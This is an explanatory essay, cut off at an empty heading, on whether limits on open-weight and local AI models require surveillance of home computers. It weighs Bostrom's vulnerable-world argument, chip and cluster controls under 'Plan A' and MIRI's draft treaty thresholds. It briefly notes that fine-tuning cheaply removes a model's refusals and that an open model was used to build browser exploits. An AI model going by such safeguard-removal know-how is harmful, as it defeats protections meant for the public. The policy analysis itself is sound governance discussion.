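# Does limiting local and open-weight AI require surveillance of private computers?

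## What local and open-weight models are, and what a limit on them could cover

A finished AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Most people use such models over the internet, while the file stays on the developer's servers. Some developers publish the file instead, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own machine, such as a company server or a gaming PC.

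Local and open-weight models complicate efforts to pause or restrict AI. Critics argue that a limit on them could work only with surveillance of private computers, while others reply that controlling chips, data centres, developers or download sites would be enough. Whether surveillance is needed depends largely on what the limit forbids and how much hardware the model needs.

### Weights, training and inference

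The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the values that define a model's behaviour, produced by a very resource-intensive training process. During training, the program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each position in a long stream of text, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. During inference, when the finished model is used, the weights stay fixed and the program computes its output one token at a time.

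Training a model takes far more computation than running it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The model has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, each weight used requires two operations, so generating a token takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. At that rate, a user would have to generate roughly a hundred trillion tokens to match the computation used in training. Training a leading model therefore takes a cluster, meaning thousands of linked chips in a data centre, while a single computer may be enough to run one.

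Fine-tuning falls between the two. It means training the finished weights a little further on a small set of examples. This can give a model a new speciality, and it can also remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues note that removing it takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the same point in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a leading Chinese open model. A person who hosts the model can get round its safeguards, however well they stand up to clever prompts.

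An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, alter and run. "Open-source" traditionally implies that the training code and data are public too, but most "open" AI releases leave those out. The weights matter most to a regulator because they are all a person needs to use and repurpose the model. Local use means running a model on hardware the user controls, with no provider in between.

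The National Law Review reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign access to its two newest closed models. Anthropic could not easily screen its users by nationality, so, according to Dawn, it took the models offline for everyone. Such a letter could not have switched off an open model that people had already downloaded, because the developer has no control over the copies and nobody can recall them.

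### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model runs at home is mostly a question of memory, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of the graphics card or computer while the model works. The size follows from a one-line rule:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each of a model's weights in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, which shrinks the file in proportion. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB and one with a trillion takes up 500 GB.

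| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | What holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | Two gaming cards, or a large desktop machine |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 235 GB | 117.5 GB | A 128 GB desktop machine, barely |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | A server, or several linked desktops |
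| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |

Moderate rounding does little harm. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one that its developer Z.ai serves to customers, and still reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. More extreme rounding lowers the model's quality.

The rule gives a minimum, since a running model also needs working space. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, August 2025) estimated how large a model Nvidia's best gaming cards can hold in practice. It counted 0.54 bytes per parameter for a typical 4-bit model, plus about 7 GB for the cache of intermediate results that builds up over 8,000 tokens of text and about 2 GB of overhead. That limits the 24 GB RTX 4090 to around 27 billion parameters and the 32 GB RTX 5090 to around 40 billion. Long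 answers need a larger cache. At 20,000 tokens it grows to about 16 GB, and by the same calculation the RTX 5090 then has room for only about 25 billion parameters. A user can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but the output is much slower.

Desktop machines with more memory can run larger models. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter on local AI, gives 128 GB as the ceiling for a single machine and expects it to hold at least through the end of 2026. That figure is one commentator's rather than a manufacturer's specification, and the newsletter also describes enthusiasts who exceed it by linking several ordinary machines. At 4 bits per parameter, 128 GB can hold somewhat more than 200 billion parameters.

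The largest open models are far too big for home computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4 bits, its weights alone would fill 44 RTX 5090 cards or eleven 128 GB desktops. In practice, people who want to run such a model rent servers, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on data-centre chips in the cloud. Renting doesn't involve the developer, but it does involve a hosting company, which has a customer account, a payment record and the machine. Open-weight use is therefore not always local, and a rule that applies to hosting companies can cover much of it without involving anyone's home computer.

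### How far open models and home computers lag behind

The models a home user can run are weaker than the best closed models for two reasons. The best open models are themselves weaker than the best closed ones, and they are too large for home hardware.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Two smaller open models of the kind people can often run locally, Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 each. The gap between the best open model, which runs on servers, and these smaller models (27 points) is larger than the gap between the best closed and open models (18 points), although a point may not mean the same at both ends of the index.

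Most estimates put the best open models, regardless of size, four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open model had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its method is lenient because it counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is also a six-month lag. An earlier CAISI test, summarised in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

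The longer estimates deserve more weight because developers of open models seem to tune them harder towards public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while an unpublished CAISI test placed it clearly below the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI adds that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so open models may be even further behind what those companies have internally.

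Hacking ability is assessed separately because it is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. By October 2026 the best open model was GLM-5.3, and Barry put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that even Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter chip controls may increase the general lag to nine months, but this is conjecture so far.

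The lag for home hardware is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's August 2025 study found that models running on a single gaming card matched the closed frontier of six to twelve months earlier, depending on the test. That figure already includes both causes of lag, but it may now be too short. In Epoch AI's data from that month, the best home-sized model scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index against 69 for GPT-5, a far smaller gap than 20 against 65. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so the pairs are not strictly comparable. In a talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), an advocate of local AI, forecasts that a model in GLM-5.2's class will fit on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. If he is right, and if CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.2 holds, a home computer would reach the closed frontier of December 2025 around the end of 2027, two years later.

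The AI that people can run on home computers is improving mainly because models are getting better, since the memory in those machines has barely grown. Companies train most of these models on clusters and then publish them, so a limit on training or publishing would slow that improvement without anyone inspecting home computers. It would not affect the model files people already have.

### Four things a limit can forbid

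An AI pause, meaning a binding halt or ceiling on the development of more capable AI, would mainly limit the training of new models. Its enforcers would look at chip sales and data centres, and would deal with companies and governments rather than private individuals. How long that remains true depends on how much computing power training a dangerous model takes.

A limit could apply to developers who want to publish the weights of a finished model. Publication is easy to notice because users have to be able to find the weights. The limit is harder to enforce, because it has to bind the developer before the weights are released and the strongest open models come from Chinese companies outside the reach of American or European law.

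**Having or sharing weights that are already public.** The National Law Review reports more than one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. That figure counts downloads rather than people, but a great many private disks clearly hold copies of open models. Sharing through a public website is visible, and the operator can stop it, but a downloaded file can sit unseen on a disconnected drive under any name. To ban possession, a legislature would need a possession offence, which would make it a crime to have the weights regardless of how they are used. Enforcers could then wait until a copy turned up in another investigation, or they could search for copies, which is mainly what people who fear surveillance are worried about.

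A limit could cover **particular harmful uses**, such as fraud or breaking into computers. The same software can serve lawful and criminal purposes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A thief could do the same. Such a crime often leaves a victim and traces outside the offender's computer, so the police can start from the harm. Licence terms are a weak substitute for criminal law. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. To prevent a harmful use rather than punish it, a legislature would have to act on the model before release or on the machine that runs it.

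### Where a rule can apply

Between the factory and the user a model passes several points at which a government can intervene.

- **Chip:** the makers and sellers of AI processors. Since January 2026 the United States has reviewed exports of a class of advanced Nvidia chips to China case by case, and cloud companies that receive them must promise not to transfer weights trained on them.
- **Cluster:** the operators of data centres large enough for training.
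- **Developer:** the company that trains the model and decides whether to publish it.
- **Download site:** above all Hugging Face, which offered more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025.
- **Host:** companies that rent out servers or run open models for paying customers.
- **Device:** the user's own laptop, phone or home server, also known as the endpoint.
- **Court:** the prosecution or civil suit after somebody has done something unlawful.

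Many users depend on chips, large clusters and the main download site, but few parties control them. This makes them chokepoints, where a government can enforce a rule on those few parties. A rule on users' devices would apply to as many parties as there are computer owners.

Even rules that operate on private computers differ in whether they give others information about the user. With endpoint restriction, the device blocks a function without notifying anyone. With endpoint monitoring, software on the device inspects or records what the user does, and someone else can examine the record. With endpoint reporting, the device sends its findings about the user to a company or authority without a request. A rule that operates on private computers therefore doesn't necessarily involve surveillance, since restriction limits what owners can do with their machines but gives nobody information about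 them.

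## The argument that limits lead to monitoring of private computers

People who argue that a limit on local AI ends in surveillance usually leave some of their steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI that can help cause a disaster will eventually fit on ordinary hardware.
2. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall the copies.
3. A few people who misuse it are enough to cause a disaster.
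4. So a limit works only if its enforcers can reach every machine that could run the model.
5. So the enforcers have to watch every machine.

The first three lines are claims about the world, and the last two are inferences, which can fail even if all three claims are true. A government might stop a dangerous model before anyone publishes it, leaving no copies to track down. Or it might use endpoint restriction, which can apply to every machine without monitoring any of them.

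### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most careful treatment of these steps, though it predates useful AI models that run on home computers. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

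Bostrom's main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city without coordinating, because every large population contains a few who would do it out of hatred, for extortion, under a delusion or just to see what happens. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

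The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

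Whether a technology is this dangerous depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a deadly enough pathogen in that time, a single success anywhere could kill billions. The claim that a few misusers suffice (premise 3) is therefore much stronger for a model that helps cause a pandemic than for one that helps with fraud or ordinary hacking.

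Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Keeping the discovery secret fails because other people will eventually make it too. Restricting materials works well for some technologies, but not for those made from common materials such as glass and batteries. Punishment does not deter everyone, and he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

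To show what this could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream continuously to AI systems. When the software flags something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It would not have to break encryption, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of how a government could use such a system.

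Bostrom is analyzing what prevention would take, and he attaches several reservations. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says little about the difficulties of mass surveillance and almost nothing about its downsides, because he considers them well known, and he doesn't say whether the world should build it. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever takes power. He suggests starting with narrower measures. In biology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

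Bostrom's paper mentions AI as a danger only in passing, mainly as one of several technologies that might tempt states to strike first. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help with dangers of that kind, and he thinks it might make matters worse. Treating a downloadable model as an easy nuke extends his argument, and the extension has a weak point. In his imagined example, the glass and batteries needed for the weapon were in every house before anyone discovered how to use them. A powerful model reaches private houses only after a developer has trained it on a cluster and someone has published or leaked the weights. Restricting access can work at that stage, and Bostrom deliberately left such a stage out of his example.

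### From Belrose to the critics of Plan A

The 2023 debate about an AI pause covered enforcement, mostly of limits on training. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would become harder to enforce over time because training hardware keeps getting cheaper and smaller. In *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate, Scott Alexander (2023) also reports her view that most such treaties fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. Belrose treats these as two independent objections in a note to her essay. She worries about a world government strong enough to enforce a moratorium, rather than about monitoring software on laptops.

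Alexander imagined governments forbidding everyone except regulated companies to own any computer bigger than a laptop. Training methods would keep getting more efficient and laptops faster, so at some point, perhaps decades away, a laptop would be enough to train a leading model. Governments would then have to ban computing, push people back to older and older machines, or accept that AI was coming, and he expected them to accept it.

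The surveillance argument depends heavily on whether ordinary hardware can train a dangerous model or only run one. If it can only run one, somebody with a large cluster has to make the weights first, and a government can regulate that developer. If a home computer could do the training, its owner could produce new weights from public data and published methods. Rules on clusters, publication and downloads would not cover this, so limits could be enforced only on the device itself. The first premise is much closer to true for running models than for training them, since home machines can already run models that trail the frontier by some distance.

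The objection returned in June 2026, when the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* argued that a pause would fail because states would cheat and nobody could force the powerful ones to comply. It added that a pause that did work "would involve systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". ICT (information and communications technology) could include home computers, but the passage is about states that do not want foreign inspectors looking at their advanced hardware and software. Inspecting a national data centre is a kind of surveillance, but it reveals little about private individuals.

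Such criticism soon focused mainly on Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). In this scenario, the United States and China agree to track AI chips and slow development, which delays AI that surpasses humans from 2030 to 2040. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that several people, whom he does not name, called the chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, paraphrases the same objection as the claim that controls on computing power amount to an authoritarian or even totalitarian dystopia. He replies that large problems often impose real burdens, which are not the same thing as authoritarianism.

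Séb Krier, another critic, objects instead to who would be in charge. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes his charge that a "cadre of elites" would cap the world's computing power and decide what research to permit, and denies that the deal creates a central planner. A government could concentrate power in this way without monitoring private computers, so Krier's charge could be right even if the surveillance argument is wrong.

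Alexander answers the panopticon charge by listing what Plan A would regulate: chip factories, large buyers and data centres. The plan would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which he calls a real loss of freedom. Developers would stop making these models, but nobody would search computers for old ones. He concedes that if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap and tax it, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Plan A's supporters thus accept that enforcement might one day reach every new machine (step 4) but deny that anyone would have to watch what people do on it (step 5).

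### What it means to say that a limit needs surveillance

The statement that a limit on local AI needs surveillance can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs.

Limits could exist without the monitoring of private computers, so the argument is false if taken literally. A ban on publishing weights applies to developers. Even a law against possessing weights could exist without monitoring, if the police acted only on copies they happened to find. Such a law would still be a limit, although many people would break it undetected, as they do with drug laws.

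A more defensible claim is that a limit cannot be *nearly complete* without monitoring. This is plausible when the model is already public and runs on home machines, one user can do intolerable harm with it, and neither better defences nor restrictions built into devices can prevent that harm. In such a case, Bostrom would agree that only close monitoring offers general protection. He adds that its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and whether the watchers can distinguish that preparation from behaviour they want to allow.

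The use of local AI is hard to observe, and good use is hard to tell from bad. A disconnected computer sends no data to anyone, and a model does much the same work whether it explains toxic chemicals to a student or to a poisoner. An owner with full control of a machine can also remove monitoring software or use an old computer that never had it. Bostrom's imagined system avoids this problem by filming the keyboard and the screen. Near-complete enforcement against copies of models that are already public may therefore be more intrusive than monitoring computers, because the state would have to watch people as well.

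The remaining political claim is that a limit might start with chips and companies, fail to stop misuse, and then expand to cover private computers. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, thought an indefinite pause would either collapse or need increasingly harsh international pressure to survive. Surveillance also tends to outlast its original purpose. Bostrom quotes Sanchez's (2013) warning that compulsory home cameras, even if officials used them lawfully for years, would be hard to dismantle and too tempting a tool in the wrong hands.

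Drug laws support both sides of this argument. Alexander points out that the ban on cocaine brought no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports, while the rules on prescription drugs such as Xanax mainly restrict factories and pharmacies. He compares Plan A to the Xanax rules. The comparison is fair for chip factories, although even the Xanax rules put each patient's purchases into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The cocaine ban may be a better guide to rules on model weights, because those rules would also cover private possession of something that people can hide and get from illegal sources. A rule on possessing weights therefore seems more likely to lead to searches than a rule on making chips.

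In 2023 Alexander thought the whole escalation unlikely. He argued that people who dislike AI enough to support a ban would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops or gaming machines, so the treaty would fail long before it produced a dictatorship. David Manheim, who favours international controls on AI, likewise noted that many treaties have done some good and none has led to global tyranny.

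Alexander also observed that California has come close to banning new housing through ordinary regulation, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state. The comparison with model weights is weak because an inspector can see an illegal house from the street but can't see weights stored on a private computer.

If people got around a limit on AI, governments would probably abandon it rather than extend it to every laptop, unless a mass-casualty attack followed. After such an attack, the limit could quickly become much more intrusive. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support extreme measures, including imprisoning many innocent people for each real plotter. Without such unmistakable evidence, he thinks the will to act might never appear.

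### How much enforcement is enough

A small calculation helps to show when a leaky limit is good enough. Suppose that N people hold a dangerous model, that each has a chance q of attempting a disaster with it in a given year, and that prevention stops a share c of those attempts. The chance that a given holder causes a disaster is then q(1 − c). If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q(1 − c)) multiplied by itself N times. For small q this is very close to exp(−Nq(1 − c)), where exp is the exponential function, so:

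yearly risk of at least one disaster ≈ 1 − exp(−Nq(1 − c))

Nq(1 − c) is the average number of disasters per year. With a million holders, q at one in a million and no prevention, the average is one. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 63% rather than 100%, because some years would have none and others would have several. The table keeps q at one in a million and varies N and c.

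| Holders (N) | Nothing prevented (c = 0) | 90% prevented (c = 0.9) | 99% prevented (c = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows N or q for any real model. Bostrom's figure of one in a million cannot be used for q because it is the share of people who cannot be deterred, not the chance that a person attacks in a given year.

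The table shows that cutting the number of holders tenfold reduces the risk as much as preventing nine in ten attempts. A rule at a chokepoint that keeps 90% of would-be holders from getting a model can therefore replace surveillance of a million people, and it doesn't have to collect any information about them. Combining the two, with 100,000 holders and 90% prevention, lowers the risk to 1%.

A high c does not have to come from watching computers, because c includes every attempt that fails for any reason. For instance, a DNA supplier might refuse a suspicious order, a friend might call the police, or the target might have already fixed its software.

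Chokepoints can't fully replace monitoring, partly because they mostly affect future models. If a million people already have a model's file, a new rule on publishing doesn't reduce N. The people most likely to cause a disaster may also be the last to give up. If a rule removes 90% of holders but only half of the dangerous ones, the average number of disasters falls from 1 to 0.5 a year, and the risk is 39% instead of the 10% in the table. Monitoring has the same weakness, since the people who most want to evade it will try hardest.

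Risk also accumulates over time. If prevention fails 10% of the time in the middle row, the yearly risk is about 10%, and the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is again 63%. A limit with a moderate failure rate can therefore allow time to develop better defences, but it is a poor permanent answer if the danger lasts for decades.

Uncertainty about q reduces how much any kind of enforcement can be expected to lower the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take. The formula gives a similar result. If Nq could lie anywhere between one thousandth and one thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely, the average risk without prevention is 54%. Halving Nq lowers it to 49%, a tenfold cut to 38%, and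 even a hundredfold cut only to 21%.

People who consider the worst values realistic will therefore find 99% prevention inadequate and lean towards total enforcement. They also have a reason to find out how dangerous a model is before its developer publishes it, while the answer can still affect how many people get a copy.

### Which steps the replies attack

Some critics deny that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that trend and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Applied to AI, his doubt challenges premise 1. Better models will fit on home computers, but they may not let an ordinary person kill millions. An attacker may still need materials, skill and time, and a model may supply only part of the skill.

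Defence and resilience address premise 3. Defence stops attacks from working, and resilience limits the damage when they do. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts, quoting the writer Sebastian Mallaby, that nobody can take back a released model. It concludes that the United States should stay ahead in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, since hackers already use open models.

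This reply is quite persuasive in cybersecurity. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox that exploited the delay between a fix being published and users installing it. Faster updates would give every attacker less time, no matter who had the model.

Biological threats are harder to defend against than software threats, because human bodies can't be patched. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), which criticises Plan A, one of the plan's co-authors wrote that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights. When another participant objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the co-author agreed that they probably would eventually, but suggested that stronger defences might prevent the worst outcomes. That is a remarkable risk to accept when the defences might not work. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies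 relative to dangerous ones, but he warns that for some dangers the attacker may keep the advantage indefinitely.

Another objection is that, even if all the premises are true, monitoring might do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that monitoring raises prevention from 90% to 99% in the middle row of the table, so that the yearly risk falls from 10% to 1%. If the monitoring system adds more than about nine percentage points to the yearly risk of an equally bad outcome, such as a lasting tyranny, it does more harm than good. If tyranny would be worse or harder to reverse, a smaller added risk would be enough. Monitoring might also drive some people who resent surveillance to violence, adding to the threats it is meant to detect.

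Bostrom anticipates this reply. He suggests that a system could require several independent parties to approve each use and could release only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a more oppressive one during a crisis. Because a monitoring system takes years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead, he sees a case for having the capability ready but mostly unused. People who most fear those doing the monitoring will find this the least acceptable part of his paper, since they would have to accept the risk of tyranny before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

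### Surveillance without monitored devices

A limit on local models could increase surveillance even if every home computer stayed private. People who could no longer run a good model themselves would use one on a company's servers, where the company can read what they write. Companies already read some of what users write. Alexander recounts that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the authorities about a ChatGPT user who had written posts about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not report it, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Canada.

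This version of the argument does not depend on the steps about reaching or watching every machine. The discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* was largely about how much would change. One participant pointed out that governments can in principle already access conversations with closed models and with open models on large rented servers, and that only a few technically skilled people run models at home.

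The critic replied that open weights also let a medium-sized company keep its data on its own servers and let small hosting firms compete on privacy. He compared local models to strong encryption. Most people never deliberately choose it, but if enough do, using it is no sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to it.

Plan A responds that consumer AI services should keep no record of conversations, a policy called zero data retention. In the same discussion, its author offered to extend this policy to a much larger share of AI use. This would reduce the records a government could later demand, but users would have to trust the provider to follow the policy and the state to leave it in place. A person who runs a model on a disconnected computer does not have to trust either.

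## Watching chips and large clusters instead of home computers

As long as only a large cluster can train a dangerous model, governments can limit AI at those clusters and leave home computers alone. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons for controlling computing power, including that frontier training requires it and that large-scale development is detectable. The computing power used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts (MW), as much as 250,000 households.

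Few companies can make the chips, either. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Governments could therefore record each AI chip when it leaves the factory, follow it to a registered data centre and send inspectors there.

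### Plan A's rules for chips and consumer hardware

Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, would monitor chips and large clusters instead of home computers. Scott Alexander summarises its rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, large buyers such as Google, and data centres would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and their chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run.

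Inspectors would learn a lot about a few companies but almost nothing about people at home. Alexander expects the rules to raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few percent, while the price of computing power falls by 30% a year. He roughly guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. His own estimate was the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted said the 20th to the 95th.

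In his comparison with Xanax, a month's supply costs only $14, but doctors and patients have to deal with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. He thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

Alexander adds that the US government introduced comparable chip rules in January 2026 and that hardly anyone called them dystopian. But those rules only cover exports to China and Macau, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews case by case. Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer must screen its customers and an independent American laboratory must test the product (BIS, 2026). A company buying chips for use in Ohio doesn't have to do any of this, but under Plan A it would have to register.

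Alexander suggests judging home computers by price. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as the unit of AI computing power, costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. Hundreds of small chips could in theory match its raw speed, but communication delays and limited memory would waste much of it. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government commandeering that many, but not in secret.

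The estimate depends on how much consumer hardware exists. Alexander says that at current growth rates, its total computing power would double from today's level in the mid-2030s. Computing power from AI chips is growing much faster. According to Epoch AI, the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But if AI caused an economic boom, factories might make far more phones and laptops, and someone could gather enough of them without attracting attention.

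To prevent this, Plan A would cap consumer production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so the chips can't train AI. Under the cap, manufacturers would trade permits to produce within a fixed total, but they could sell any number of redesigned chips. Buyers might pay more but wouldn't need a licence. A redesigned chip would be a form of endpoint restriction, but it is less clear whether it would work. Gaming, running a model and training one all use similar arithmetic, so the redesign would probably have to slow the exchange of data between chips.

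Gaming cards are harder to classify than phones. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites news reports of Chinese workshops that adapt gaming cards for data centres by adding memory or changing their shape. (GPUs are graphics chips, which also do most AI work.) The paper estimates that a well-resourced buyer could assemble a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. Officials could look for this in wholesale orders and shipments, and would have no reason to look at a person who buys one card to play games.

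### MIRI's limit of sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, wants a much lower limit. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Aaron Scher and colleagues, covers any set of AI chips or networked cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. At Alexander's price, 16 H100s cost $640,000, so few people would exceed that limit by accident.

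The draft also limits the computation in a single training run. It requires monitoring of runs above 10²² operations and bans further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. The ban on training new models starts at 10²⁴, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. Other drafts in that comparison set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, which are 10 and 1,000 times MIRI's limit.

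The chip limit restricts how quickly an unregistered cluster could reach the limits on operations. Sixteen H100s can do at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the monitoring limit, 73 days to reach the limit on further training and two years to reach the ban on new models. Real training runs often manage less than half the peak speed, so the actual times would be at least twice as long. An unregistered cluster just under the chip limit could therefore break the rule on further training within months, but would need four years or more to train a forbidden model from scratch.

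A cluster is also covered if it has more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB, so a machine that holds all of it in accelerator memory would be covered even if its owner only wanted to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at the same precision, well below the limit. An enthusiast would need more than forty RTX 5090 gaming cards to exceed the limit, assuming such cards count as AI chips.

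MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that MIRI wanted rules that nobody would break by accident but that would still stop people from networking unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model. For the connection speed, MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any home internet connection. The draft leaves out home users on the assumption that their computers can't train a dangerous model together.

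This approach involves some surveillance of people. Koopmanschap and Barten list interviews, human intelligence and monitoring AI researchers' employment among its measures. These would affect a small profession rather than every computer owner, but the authorities would learn far more about a person from them than from a register of chips.

### How small a hidden cluster can be

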